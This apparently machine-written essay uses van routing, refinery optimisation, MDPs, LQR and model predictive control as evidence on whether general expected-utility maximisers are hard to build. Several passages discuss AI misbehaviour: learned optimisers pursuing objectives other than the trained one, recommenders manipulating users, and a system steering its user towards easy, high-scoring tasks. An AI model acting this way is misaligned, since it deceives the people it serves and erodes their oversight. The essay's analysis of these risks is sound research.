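# Industrial optimisers as evidence about how hard it is to build maximisers

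## The question and the terms it needs

An industrial optimiser is a program that calculates what a machine or a business should do. Somebody specifies a quantity, such as fuel burned or hours of driving, and the program looks for the choice that makes it as small or as large as possible. Oil refineries use these programs as controllers, freight companies use them to plan deliveries, and social media platforms use related methods to pick the posts a person sees first.

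The practice is about seventy years old. In the 1950s the US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for a research centre in Pittsburgh on the planning and control of industrial operations. The economist Klein recounts that its clients wanted rules that would minimise costs under uncertain demand and be practical to compute. *Some aspects of the mathematical theory of control processes* (Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross, 1958) describes the mathematical problem in terms that still fit: maximising or minimising a function that measures performance, within physical limits and despite random effects.

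Writers on AI risk often have a far more ambitious machine in mind. In every choice it made, it would score each possible outcome, weight the scores by their probabilities and take the action with the highest average. Such machines have been defined mathematically. The best known is AIXI, which considers every computable account of its surroundings and acts to maximise expected reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of goals. No computer can run AIXI. The general obstacle, according to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, is that the theory assumes unlimited computing power for updating beliefs and searching an exponentially large space of futures.

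People disagree about whether anyone could build even a rough version. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that researchers who try to make AI act as people intend have traditionally assumed that advanced systems will behave like such maximisers. They reject this assumption, partly because most objectives would take too much computation to maximise consistently. Russell and Subramanian had already objected in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that no real system can meet the demands of perfect rationality. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, goes further and treats the idea of such maximisers as a distraction from more plausible dangers. One reader defended the idea as a theoretical tool, arguing that a maximiser of this kind would have little reason to change its own goals and so is easier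 to reason about.

Industry has routinely used optimisers for seventy years, but a general maximiser may be impossible to build. A natural explanation is that maximising is easy in a narrow domain and hard in general. Once the terms are clear, industrial practice should be good evidence about whether this is true.

### One van, three parcels

A van leaves a depot with parcels for a bakery, a pharmacy and a school, and then returns. The drive takes 10 minutes between depot and bakery, 15 between depot and pharmacy, 20 between depot and school, 12 between bakery and pharmacy, 25 between bakery and school, and 8 between pharmacy and school. The van can make its three stops in six possible orders. Going to the school, the pharmacy and the bakery, in that order, takes 20 + 8 + 12 + 10 = 50 minutes, and so does the same loop backwards. The other four orders take 58 or 72 minutes.

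Total driving time is the **objective function** here, the formula that gives every available option a number to be made as large or as small as possible. A **maximiser** is a system that chooses by searching, exactly or approximately, for the option with the best number. Minimising minutes is the same as maximising their negative, so the term covers both. A **constraint** rules options out whatever their score. If the school shuts its gate 25 minutes after the van sets off, three of the six orders are ruled out because the van would arrive too late, including the 50-minute loop driven backwards.

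Suppose the road between the pharmacy and the school crosses a swing bridge, and half the time a passing boat delays the van by 50 minutes. The route that was fastest now takes 50 minutes on a good day and 100 on a bad one, an average of 75. The route from school to bakery to pharmacy avoids the bridge and always takes 72. A program that minimises expected time chooses the 72-minute route, even though it is slower on half of all days. **Expected utility** is the same kind of probability-weighted average, taken over utility, the number the objective gives to each outcome. An **expected-utility maximiser** makes all its choices by picking the option with the highest expected utility. The van program applies this rule only to the six possible orders of stops.

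The company wants customers to get their parcels cheaply, and driving minutes are a **proxy**, a measurable quantity that the program optimises in place of what people want. Suppose the program can now also choose where to drop the parcels. It will leave all three at the bakery and drive home, for a total of 20 minutes. That is the best score so far, but two customers get nothing. This is a **Goodhart failure**, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which optimising the proxy further no longer improves the thing it stood for, or makes it worse. Levine gives the example of a content recommender whose makers want to benefit users and measure success by time on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or misinformed can score well because it holds their attention.

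A different problem is **model error**, a difference between the optimiser's model and the real system. If the drive from school to pharmacy really takes 30 minutes, longer than in the model, the van comes home late even though the program's arithmetic is correct.

The **horizon** is how far ahead a system counts the consequences of its choices. The van program's horizon ends when the van returns, so the program doesn't count the loss if a school stops ordering next month because of careless deliveries. Many industrial controllers use a short horizon and keep moving it forward. In **model predictive control** (MPC), the controller plans ahead over a limited period, carries out only the first step, takes new measurements and plans again. A van program of this type would recompute the remaining route at every stop. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (2022) explains that MPC replaces an average over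 random futures with a single forecast over a finite horizon, which is much easier to optimise.

### Searching, being trained, and fitting a description

The van program is a maximiser because of how it works internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. By this definition, good behaviour alone doesn't show that a system is an optimiser.

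A neural network could plan the van's route without searching. The company might train one on a million routes that the program had already solved, adjusting the network's parameters until its answers matched. The training is a search, but the finished network just takes in addresses and puts out an order. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which its designer optimised to keep water in but which optimises nothing itself. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls the program's method direct and the network's amortised, because training does a large computation once and each later use needs little more. The two methods should fail differently. Given correct driving times for an unfamiliar town, the search program will still find the best order, while the network can only extrapolate from its training routes.

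Many systems combine training and search. The Go program AlphaGo used a trained network to guide its search. In principle, training can also produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a network's objective might differ from the one used in training. Levine adds that an agent trained on a reward often does not end up seeking it, especially in settings unlike those it was trained in.

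Other systems can merely be described as maximising something. A driver who always goes to the bakery, the school and the pharmacy in that order, out of habit, "maximises" a function that gives 1 to that order and 0 to every other. A similar function can be written for any behaviour, including, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, that of an agent that does nothing. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) attributes the problem to functions that range over entire histories of behaviour, since some such function will fit any history.

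This matters for reading the theorem that usually comes up at this point. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose that the preferences rank every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, do not jump at tiny changes in probability, and stay the same when both lotteries are mixed in equal proportion with a third. Then there is a utility function u such that lottery L is at least as good as lottery M exactly when

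Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω. The theorem guarantees that a description exists. It doesn't follow that anything, anywhere, computes those sums, and still less that an engineer could build a machine to do it.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This gives a way to tell whether a system aims at a result or produces it by accident. The program's 72-minute route and the habitual driver's route both use the road between the bakery and the school. If that road closes permanently and the closure is entered in the map, the search program changes its route, but the habitual driver gets stuck at the barrier. Levine gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, which will keep chilling a room that is already too cold.

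The test concerns behaviour, though, so it cannot show whether a system is searching internally, and some systems steer well without searching. Abram Demski objects in *Selection vs Control* that the definition by internal search excludes guided missiles, which may follow explicit formulas to the target. His objection is fair for agency in general, but internal search is still the right criterion for studying how hard maximisers are to build, because search is the part that becomes computationally demanding.

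### Five marks of a narrow maximiser

A **narrow maximiser** works in one domain, with options, a world model and an objective that its designers fix in advance. A **general maximiser** finds its own options and builds its own world model across open-ended domains. The two differ in several ways, each of which an engineer can change independently.

1. *A fixed list of options.* The van program ranks orders of stops. It can't phone the school and ask for a later closing time, because that isn't on the list. The parcels left at the bakery show what can happen when the list grows and the objective stays the same.
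2. *A supplied model.* Somebody typed in the driving times. A program that learned them from GPS records would have lost this mark and kept the rest. In chess and Go the rules are the model, and they are exact, which is one reason Millidge gives in *AGI will have learnt utility functions* for the success of search in those games.
3. *A supplied objective.* The alternative is a system that has to find out what to maximise. It might learn a scoring function from examples, or work it out from what people do.
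4. *A limited horizon.* Consequences beyond a certain point count for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that a system with a time-bounded objective has no incentive to keep operating once the time is up.
5. *No representation of itself or its operators.* The van is on the program's map, but the program and the dispatcher are not. An algorithm like this cannot prefer to avoid being switched off, since nothing in its model corresponds to the switch. Oddly enough, standard expected-utility theory has the same gap: it usually places the agent outside its environment, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out, although real agents are part of theirs.

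A system can lack one mark of a local tool and still be one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count theorem provers as local tools despite their long reasoning, and self-driving cars despite their relative independence. Losing several marks together can matter more than losing any one. They consider a system whose user sets the task, or context, c, and whose score R(s, c) depends on that task and the state of the world s. If the system adds up its scores over all tasks, it gains by steering the user towards tasks that score highly. In the van example, the program would gain by persuading the dispatcher to set easy days. With a one-day horizon it would gain nothing from this, and without a model of the dispatcher it couldn't plan it.

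### The standard model

The van program and AIXI, like much of modern engineering, follow what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the standard model. In this model, described in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Russell traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and not ends, through the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who proposed maximising expected value, to von Neumann and Morgenstern. AI adopted it in the 1940s and 1950s. Other fields have their own versions. Control theorists minimise cost functions, operations researchers (who plan things like transport and stock) maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

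The likeness extends beyond vocabulary. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) argues that one mathematical framework covers more than fifteen fields that study sequential decisions under uncertainty. This is why a refinery can be evidence about AI at all. But a shared form is a fairly weak link, because the fields differ in how many of the five marks they have, and a result about controllers with all five may not apply to a system with two.

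Russell thinks the standard model is a mistake. Outside artificial settings such as a game board, he argues, people are very unlikely to specify their objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue the wrong objective more effectively. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites recommenders that learn to change their users. He proposes replacing the standard model with the assistance game, in which the machine must maximise a reward function that only the human knows. It begins with probabilities over what the function might be and revises them as it watches the human act. This machine is still a maximiser, but it lacks the third mark and at least part of the fifth, because it needs a model of the human whose reward function it is trying to learn. Russell still accepts the standard model where people can fully specify their objectives "within the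 machine's scope of action", which is close to saying that it suits narrow domains.

### The claim under test

The claim is that narrow maximisation is easy and general maximisation is hard. "Easy" can mean at least three things, and people switch between these meanings.

*Computing* is finding the best option once the problem has been written down. Even this can be hard, since three stops can be visited in six orders but twenty stops in about 2.4 quintillion. *Formulating* is turning a real situation into options, constraints, a model and an objective that a machine can use. In the van's case, somebody had to find out about the gate and the bridge. *Getting good results* means that the chosen route works well when the van drives it. Demski's essay has the clearest account of why this differs from computing. A search can do only as well as its model allows, but we judge the system by its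 real consequences.

The first part of the claim is stronger if software routinely finds the best answer, or one provably close to it, on problems of commercial size, and if companies keep such systems running for years and can measure the savings. It is weaker if the software fails on modest, well-defined problems, if most of the work is formulating the problem, or if the proxy keeps improving while the thing it stood for gets worse. The answer could easily differ among the three kinds of ease.

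Proofs that most objectives take too much computation to maximise would support the second part, and so would repeated breakdowns as engineers remove the marks of narrowness. Another argument is that the objective itself is hard to formulate. In *AGI will have learnt utility functions* (November 2022), Millidge tries to write an objective for a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. If the function scores what the machine sees, the machine does best by staring at paperclips, and it loses points when it looks away to make more. If the function scores the machine's internal picture of the world, the programmer has to know in advance how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips, and the function breaks when that representation changes. Millidge admits that this does not prove the task impossible. A reader replied that a machine with a broken objective might still pursue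 some bizarre goal with perfect coherence. That seems right, so the argument supports only the weaker claim that the maximiser people want is hard to build, not that any maximiser is.

The best evidence against the second part would be a system that found its own options, learned its own model and increased one objective across unrelated domains, changing its methods when the world changed. Broad competence alone wouldn't be enough. AI agents already browse the web, write and run code and carry out complex projects, and by Levine's account the best of them, as of May 2026, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. This shows that general competence is possible at that level, but leaves open whether it comes from searching for the highest value of anything. Finding no general maximisers in industry wouldn't prove much either, since a refinery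 has never had any use for one.

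## Complexity theory: which objectives can be maximised

Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. It bears only on the first kind of ease, computing, because it assumes the problem has already been written down. An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if, even on the worst input of size n, its number of steps stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³. Doubling n multiplies that limit by eight. An exponential limit such as 2ⁿ doubles every time n grows by one. Theorists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and intractable if none does.

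### Linear and convex problems

In a **linear program**, the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. A refinery deciding how many barrels of each crude oil to buy has one, provided that each barrel adds a fixed amount to profit and takes up a fixed amount of tank space and furnace time. The task is to choose numbers x₁, …, x_d that

maximise c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d, subject to Ax ≤ b,

where c lists the profit per barrel, and each row of A, with its entry in b, expresses one limit. The limits enclose a flat-sided region, a polyhedron, and one of its corners is always among the best points. The classic algorithm, the simplex method, walks from corner to corner along the edges until no neighbouring corner is better.

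Linear programming has been known to be tractable since Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains the weakness in Khachiyan's guarantee, which allows the number of arithmetic operations to grow with the number of digits in the data. If the refinery quotes its prices to ten decimal places instead of two, the algorithm may take more steps. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Éva Tardos found such algorithms in the 1980s for some special cases, such as network flows. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* still called the general case an outstanding open question. OpenAI released an AI solution the next month. This is a great result in mathematics, but it doesn't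 change which problems are tractable, since linear programming was already polynomial.

OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on the same day. The conjecture concerns how long the simplex method's walk has to be. Hirsch had asked whether, in a polyhedron with n sides and d dimensions, n − d edges are enough to get from any corner to any other. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010 that needed about 5 per cent more. This left the weaker conjecture that some polynomial in n and d is enough. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls trying to settle it through an online collaboration. The AI proof constructs polyhedra with corners farther apart than any polynomial allows. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't run in polynomial time, whatever rule it uses to choose edges.

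The construction is not a practical concern for refineries. The number of dimensions in its smallest polyhedron is 1 followed by 10¹⁹ zeros, according to a figure Huiberts got from an AI model. Real simplex programs also use tricks that the conjecture ignores, such as slightly shifting the constraints, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with this kind of shift run in polynomial time.

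**Convex optimisation** allows curves and keeps much of the ease. A function f that somebody wants to minimise is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph:

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

The set of allowed points must also be convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its members. Then a point that can't be improved by small moves is the best point anywhere in the set, because there is no lower valley elsewhere. Under mild conditions, standard methods come as close to the optimum as the user likes, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of correct digits. The conditions matter because, for some convex problems, even checking whether a point satisfies the constraints is intractable as far as anyone knows.

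### Whole numbers

A delivery company has to load whole parcels, whereas a refinery can buy half a barrel of oil. Suppose a van can carry 10 kilograms. One parcel weighs 6 kilograms and earns £9, and two others each weigh 5 kilograms and earn £7. If the company could cut parcels up, it would take the first and four fifths of another, for £14.60. Rounding this down to whole parcels leaves only the first, for £9. The best load of whole parcels is the two £7 ones, for £14, which leaves out the parcel that earns the most per kilogram.

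This is an **integer program**, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Integer programming is **NP-hard**, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard.

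The parcel example also shows how software gets round this difficulty. The version that allows parcels to be cut up is an easy linear program, and its answer of £14.60 is a ceiling on what any load of whole parcels can earn. Since payments come in whole pounds, a program that finds a load worth £14 has proved it is the best possible and can stop without trying every load. Solvers apply the same method on a large scale by splitting a problem into cases, computing a ceiling for each, and discarding every case whose ceiling is below the value of the best solution found so far.

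A company might settle for a nearly optimal answer, and theorists have asked how close to optimal a fast algorithm can be guaranteed to get. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture (2002) is about problems with many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from problems in which almost none can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) says more loosely that such problems can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

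OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that it is therefore NP-hard, for a range of optimisation problems, to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. One of these problems is Max Cut, which a manager faces when dividing drivers into two shifts so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible work apart. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and a higher guarantee is now known to be NP-hard. Earlier proofs had shown this only for guarantees above about 94 per cent. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Aaronson quotes, noticed that the release also contained proofs for Max Cut and similar problems without relying on the conjecture.

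The proof therefore makes the limits on approximation more certain, but they still depend on P ≠ NP, which is believed but not proven. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, writing in *Open No More* the day after the release, points out that none of the October results brings that question closer to an answer (Fortnow 2026). The limits also apply only to guarantees for the worst input, so a manager with a particular set of quarrels may well get the perfect rota.

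### Decisions over time

A **Markov decision process**, or MDP, is a model of repeated choice under chance. At each step the system is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. In the notation of *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, Pr(s, a, t) is the probability that the action leads to state t, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. A discount γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Richard Bellman, one of the authors of the 1958 control paper, showed that the value V(s) of a state, meaning the total discounted reward that the best choices will earn from there on average, satisfies

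V(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ_t Pr(s, a, t) V(t).

**Bellman's equation** lets an agent that knows the values plan a long sequence of decisions by looking only one step ahead at a time, because V(t) already includes the effect of choosing optimally afterwards.

Suppose a van in good condition earns £100 a day and has an even chance of being worn by the next morning. A worn van earns £50 a day and stays worn until the company books a service. The van spends the next day in the garage, earning nothing, and comes back in good condition the day after. With γ = 0.9, the equation gives values of about £660 for a good van, £585 for a worn one and £594 for one in the garage. Booking a service for a worn van is worth 50 + 0.9 × 594, or about £585. Waiting another day is worth 50 + 0.9 × 585, or about £576, so the company should book now. A lower γ acts like a shorter planning horizon. With γ = 0.5, the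 company should never service a worn van, because driving it forever is worth £100 and booking a service is worth about £92.

A computer can find the values by starting with zeros and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to all the states. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that MDPs, which were already known to take polynomial time, are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Spreading the work over a great many processors therefore probably won't speed it up much.

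A slow algorithm is weak evidence that a problem is hard, because some popular methods are slower than the problem requires. Policy iteration, for example, alternates between valuing the current choices and switching to better ones. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this method can take exponentially many rounds even when the result of every action is certain, although another rule solves the same problems in strongly polynomial time.

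All these results measure the size of a problem by its number of states. Engineers usually describe a system by variables, such as temperatures and stock levels, and with ten possible values for each of k variables there are 10ᵏ states. With twenty variables, a computer that updated a billion states a second would need about 3,200 years to update each state once. Bellman called this rapid growth the **curse of dimensionality**. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling warned in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) that efficiency in theory had not produced practical algorithms for large problems. For MDPs specified compactly, by variables instead of a list of states, theorists have proved without assuming P ≠ NP that the worst cases take exponential time.

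The right structure can remove the curse of dimensionality completely. If each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the present values and actions, plus random noise, and the cost is a convex quadratic function, Bellman's equation has a closed-form solution. For twenty variables, storing the varying part of the value function then takes 210 numbers instead of 10²⁰. Control engineers have relied on this special case since the 1960s.

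### Hidden states and unknown worlds

Surprisingly, adding an opponent to an MDP doesn't make it much harder to solve. The November 2026 results that Kalai lists include a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games of chance in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see everything. Hiding the state makes the problem much harder. Suppose the company can't inspect the van and has only the driver's daily report, which is sometimes wrong. The best action then depends on the probability that the van is worn, and therefore on the whole history of reports. With two possible actions and two possible reports a day, there are about 10³⁰⁸ different plans for ten days.

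Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version, the partially observed MDP, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and its hardest members are probably harder than anything in NP. They also considered letting the company plan for as long as it likes beforehand, so that it needs only quick decisions on the road, but this probably doesn't help. The problem gets easier if the company receives no reports at all, because a plan is then just a fixed list of actions. In that case it is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP.

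Approximation helps less here than it does for parcels, because designers have to choose between speed and a guarantee of a result close to the best. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several versions of the problem, fast algorithms either cannot give that guarantee or could do so only if widely believed conjectures such as P ≠ NP were false.

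If the process has no time limit, no algorithm can decide, however long it runs, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold for every such problem. Approximating the best probability is also undecidable. If rewards are discounted, those in the distant future are worth almost nothing, so a program can ignore them and get as close to the best value as the user likes, though this may take an enormous amount of time.

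The company at least knew what a worn van was and how often vans wear out. Nobody supplies AIXI with a model. It considers every program q that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives a history of them the weight

Σ 2^(−length of q),

where the sum runs over all programs that would produce this history in response to AIXI's actions. A program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then alternates between averaging over what might happen and maximising over what it might do, as in Bellman's equation, except that whole histories take the place of states.

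The sum makes AIXI **uncomputable**. Calculating it requires determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever without producing one, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, also defined a computable version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. The computation it needs per decision grows as t × 2ˡ. If l is 1,000, about the length of a 125-character sentence, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹.

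### From "intractable" to "hard to build"

The intractability of general maximisation is a sound reason to think nobody will build an exact general maximiser, but it doesn't rule out an approximate one. Integer programming is also intractable in general, yet freight companies find it useful. Fortnow (2025), in *AI and Intro Theory*, observes that software can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of integer programming and the travelling salesman problem, and calls NP-completeness a starting point for trying other approaches. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, had few real-world problems left, apart from breaking codes, that still needed P = NP. A proof of hardness requires only that some inputs be very hard, and delivery companies may never meet those inputs.

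Ordinary business includes both tractable problems, such as allocating barrels of oil, and intractable ones, such as routing parcels. The narrowness of their domains therefore doesn't explain why industrial optimisers work.

Still, the success of integer programming depends partly on selection. People write down problems that the software can handle, simplify the ones it can't, and drop the rest. A machine that found its own options in an open-ended world would have no one to do this for it. It would also usually lack anything like the £14.60 ceiling, which shows how far the solver's answer could be from the best one. Intractability is therefore a reason to expect that general maximisers will be difficult to build, but it doesn't prove that they can't be built.

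An episode from October 2026 shows that the theorems can mean little for actual machines, whether they make a problem look hard or easy. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a long list of simple conditions. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0, and researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass found a simpler proof a month later.

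Although ETH turned out to be false, software has not become faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version will ever beat the methods practical solvers already use. For the travelling salesman problem, the algorithm offers no gain even in theory, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

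A dangerous system also wouldn't have to be optimal. Perfect play in chess provably takes exponential time as the board grows, and chess programs don't play perfectly even on the ordinary board, but they beat every human. In a conflict, it matters how well a system does compared with its opponents, who face the same intractable problems. Russell and Subramanian proposed the program that does best on a given machine as a standard, which fits this better than perfect rationality. On a machine with finite memory such a program must exist, since there are only finitely many to compare, but that doesn't make it easy to find.

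*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival. Because maximising utility is intractable, every physical system with goals is at best what Grace calls a "pseudo-agent", a system that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser. Humans are pseudo-agents too, and Grace thinks they already resemble maximisers enough to be alarming. Grace describes something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, far along it, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

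But Grace also uses the spectrum to argue for a less worrying possibility. A machine made of a huge number of fixed reflexes might reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to do it, and nothing in its design would push it to become more like a maximiser. This machine and the empire builder both fall short of the optimum, so a proof that exact maximisation is intractable applies equally to both and can't show which one engineers are more likely to build.

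## Deployment surveys: optimal control in industry

Refineries and chemical plants have used optimisers for about half a century, which makes them the longest practical test of maximising. The theory behind these programs began with linear systems and quadratic cost functions, the special case that avoids the curse of dimensionality.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

A controller measures a machine at regular intervals and adjusts something, such as a valve. The **linear-quadratic regulator** (LQR) is a controller for systems whose next state is a weighted sum of the present state x and the adjustment u:

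x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k).

Both x and u are deviations from the values the engineers want. The LQR minimises the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future steps, where Q is the price of being off target and R is the price of acting. Because the terms are squares, doubling an error quadruples its cost. The lowest possible total cost from state x is xᵀPx, where P solves the **Riccati equation**,

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

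This is Bellman's equation with the minimisation already worked out by calculus.

With one variable, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose the liquid in a tank is x centimetres above its target, and each minute a valve changes the level by u. Then x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and let the cost each minute be x² + u². If the lowest total cost is Px², Bellman's equation becomes

Px² = min_u [x² + u² + P(x + u)²].

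Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(1 + P). Substituting this back gives P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.618 and the gain, P/(1 + P), is about 0.618. The valve should therefore remove 61.8 per cent of the error every minute. An error of 10 centimetres falls to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56, and the total cost is about 162. Removing all 10 centimetres in the first minute would cost 200.

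The installed controller only multiplies the level by −0.618. Because it doesn't search, it would not be an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even though its behaviour is exactly optimal. An engineer did the optimising earlier, by solving the equation.

If the instruments are noisy or can't measure the whole state, engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by combining the model's prediction with the latest measurement. The controller then applies the same gain to the estimate. This is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, and it is optimal when the noise follows a bell curve. Handling hidden states here only requires solving a second Riccati equation, whereas they made the van company's planning problem far harder.

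*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) cites an estimate that LQG may have thousands of real applications. Steel mills use it to control the tension of the metal between rollers, according to Craig, Aldrich and colleagues in *Control in the Process Industries* (2011). But it had little effect in refineries and chemical plants, and Qin and Badgwell list the reasons. A plant usually makes the most money when it runs at several limits at once, such as a furnace as hot as its metal allows and a pump at full speed, but LQG theory generally left limits out. Real units are also nonlinear, and they change as catalysts age. They differ so much from one another that a model built from physics and chemistry rarely pays for itself, whereas aerospace companies can afford accurate models. LQG also has no guaranteed tolerance for errors in the model, as John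 Doyle proved in 1978. Some plants had goals that didn't fit a quadratic formula.

The method failed to spread even though computing the optimum was about as easy as it ever gets. Qin and Badgwell suspect that the main reason was cultural. Many of the technicians and engineers who ran plants had never encountered the theory, and others thought it impractical. The difficulty of formulating a real plant in the method's terms also limited its use.

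### Model predictive control

Engineers in industry developed model predictive control (MPC) in the 1970s, largely to deal with limits. Shell first used its version in 1973. An MPC program solves a new optimisation problem at every step, so it can include whatever limits apply at the time.

Suppose the valve on the tank can remove at most 4 centimetres a minute, and the controller plans two minutes ahead. It uses its model to predict the levels that would follow from different pairs of moves, then chooses the pair within the limit that minimises its objective function, which is to remove 4 centimetres and then 3. The valve carries out only the first move. The model predicts a level of 6, but the next measurement is 7 because more liquid flowed in than expected. The controller discards the rest of its plan and solves the problem again from 7, which gives 4 centimetres and then 1.5. This feedback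 partly corrects for the model's error, even though nobody has found its cause.

The short horizon does little harm in this case. Without the valve limit, looking one, two or three minutes ahead gives first moves of 5, 6 and 6.15 centimetres, compared with 6.18 for the infinite horizon. In a plant, engineers generally make the horizon long enough to include the full effect of every planned move. Most commercial products minimise a quadratic cost. With a linear model and linear limits, this is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably.

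MPC sits in the middle of a hierarchy. In the typical plant that Qin and Badgwell describe, a program at the top searches about once a day for the most profitable steady operation of the whole site. Below it, a local optimiser for each unit refines the targets about once an hour. Every minute, the MPC program moves the unit towards these targets while keeping it within its limits. It does this by sending instructions to simple PID controllers, which adjust the valves every second.

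Most of the money from better control comes from setting targets closer to the limit. Jacques Richalet and colleagues, who published the first account of industrial MPC in 1976, pointed out that holding a temperature steadier is worth little in itself. If a furnace must stay below 500 degrees and its temperature swings by 10 degrees either way, the operators have to aim for 490. If better control cuts the swings to 2 degrees, they can aim for 498 and get more out of the same furnace. Richalet's team reported gains of $150,000 a year from one refinery column, and energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns at a plastics plant.

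This arrangement divides the pursuit of profit among several programs. The usual MPC objective measures distances from targets, and the program cannot check whether those targets are sensible. This makes it even narrower than the van program, which minimised something its owners paid for.

### Deliberate shortcuts

The vendors of MPC software often settle for less than the optimum. Suppose two valves drain a tank that is 9 centimetres too full, and the goal is to minimise the square of the remaining error plus the square of what each valve removes. Without limits, each valve should remove 3 centimetres. If the first can remove only 1, the second should remove 4 to compensate, which gives a total of 4² + 1² + 4² = 33.

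A product called PFC ignores the limits while it calculates and then cuts back any move that is too large. Here it would remove 1 and 3 centimetres, at a cost of 35. DMC-plus, another product, fixes the first valve at its limit and recalculates the second, which gives the right answer in this example but not in every larger one. According to Qin and Badgwell, the loss from such shortcuts is hard to predict but typically acceptable. The shortcuts make the calculation fast enough for very large problems and very quick machines, and PFC can be used to track missiles.

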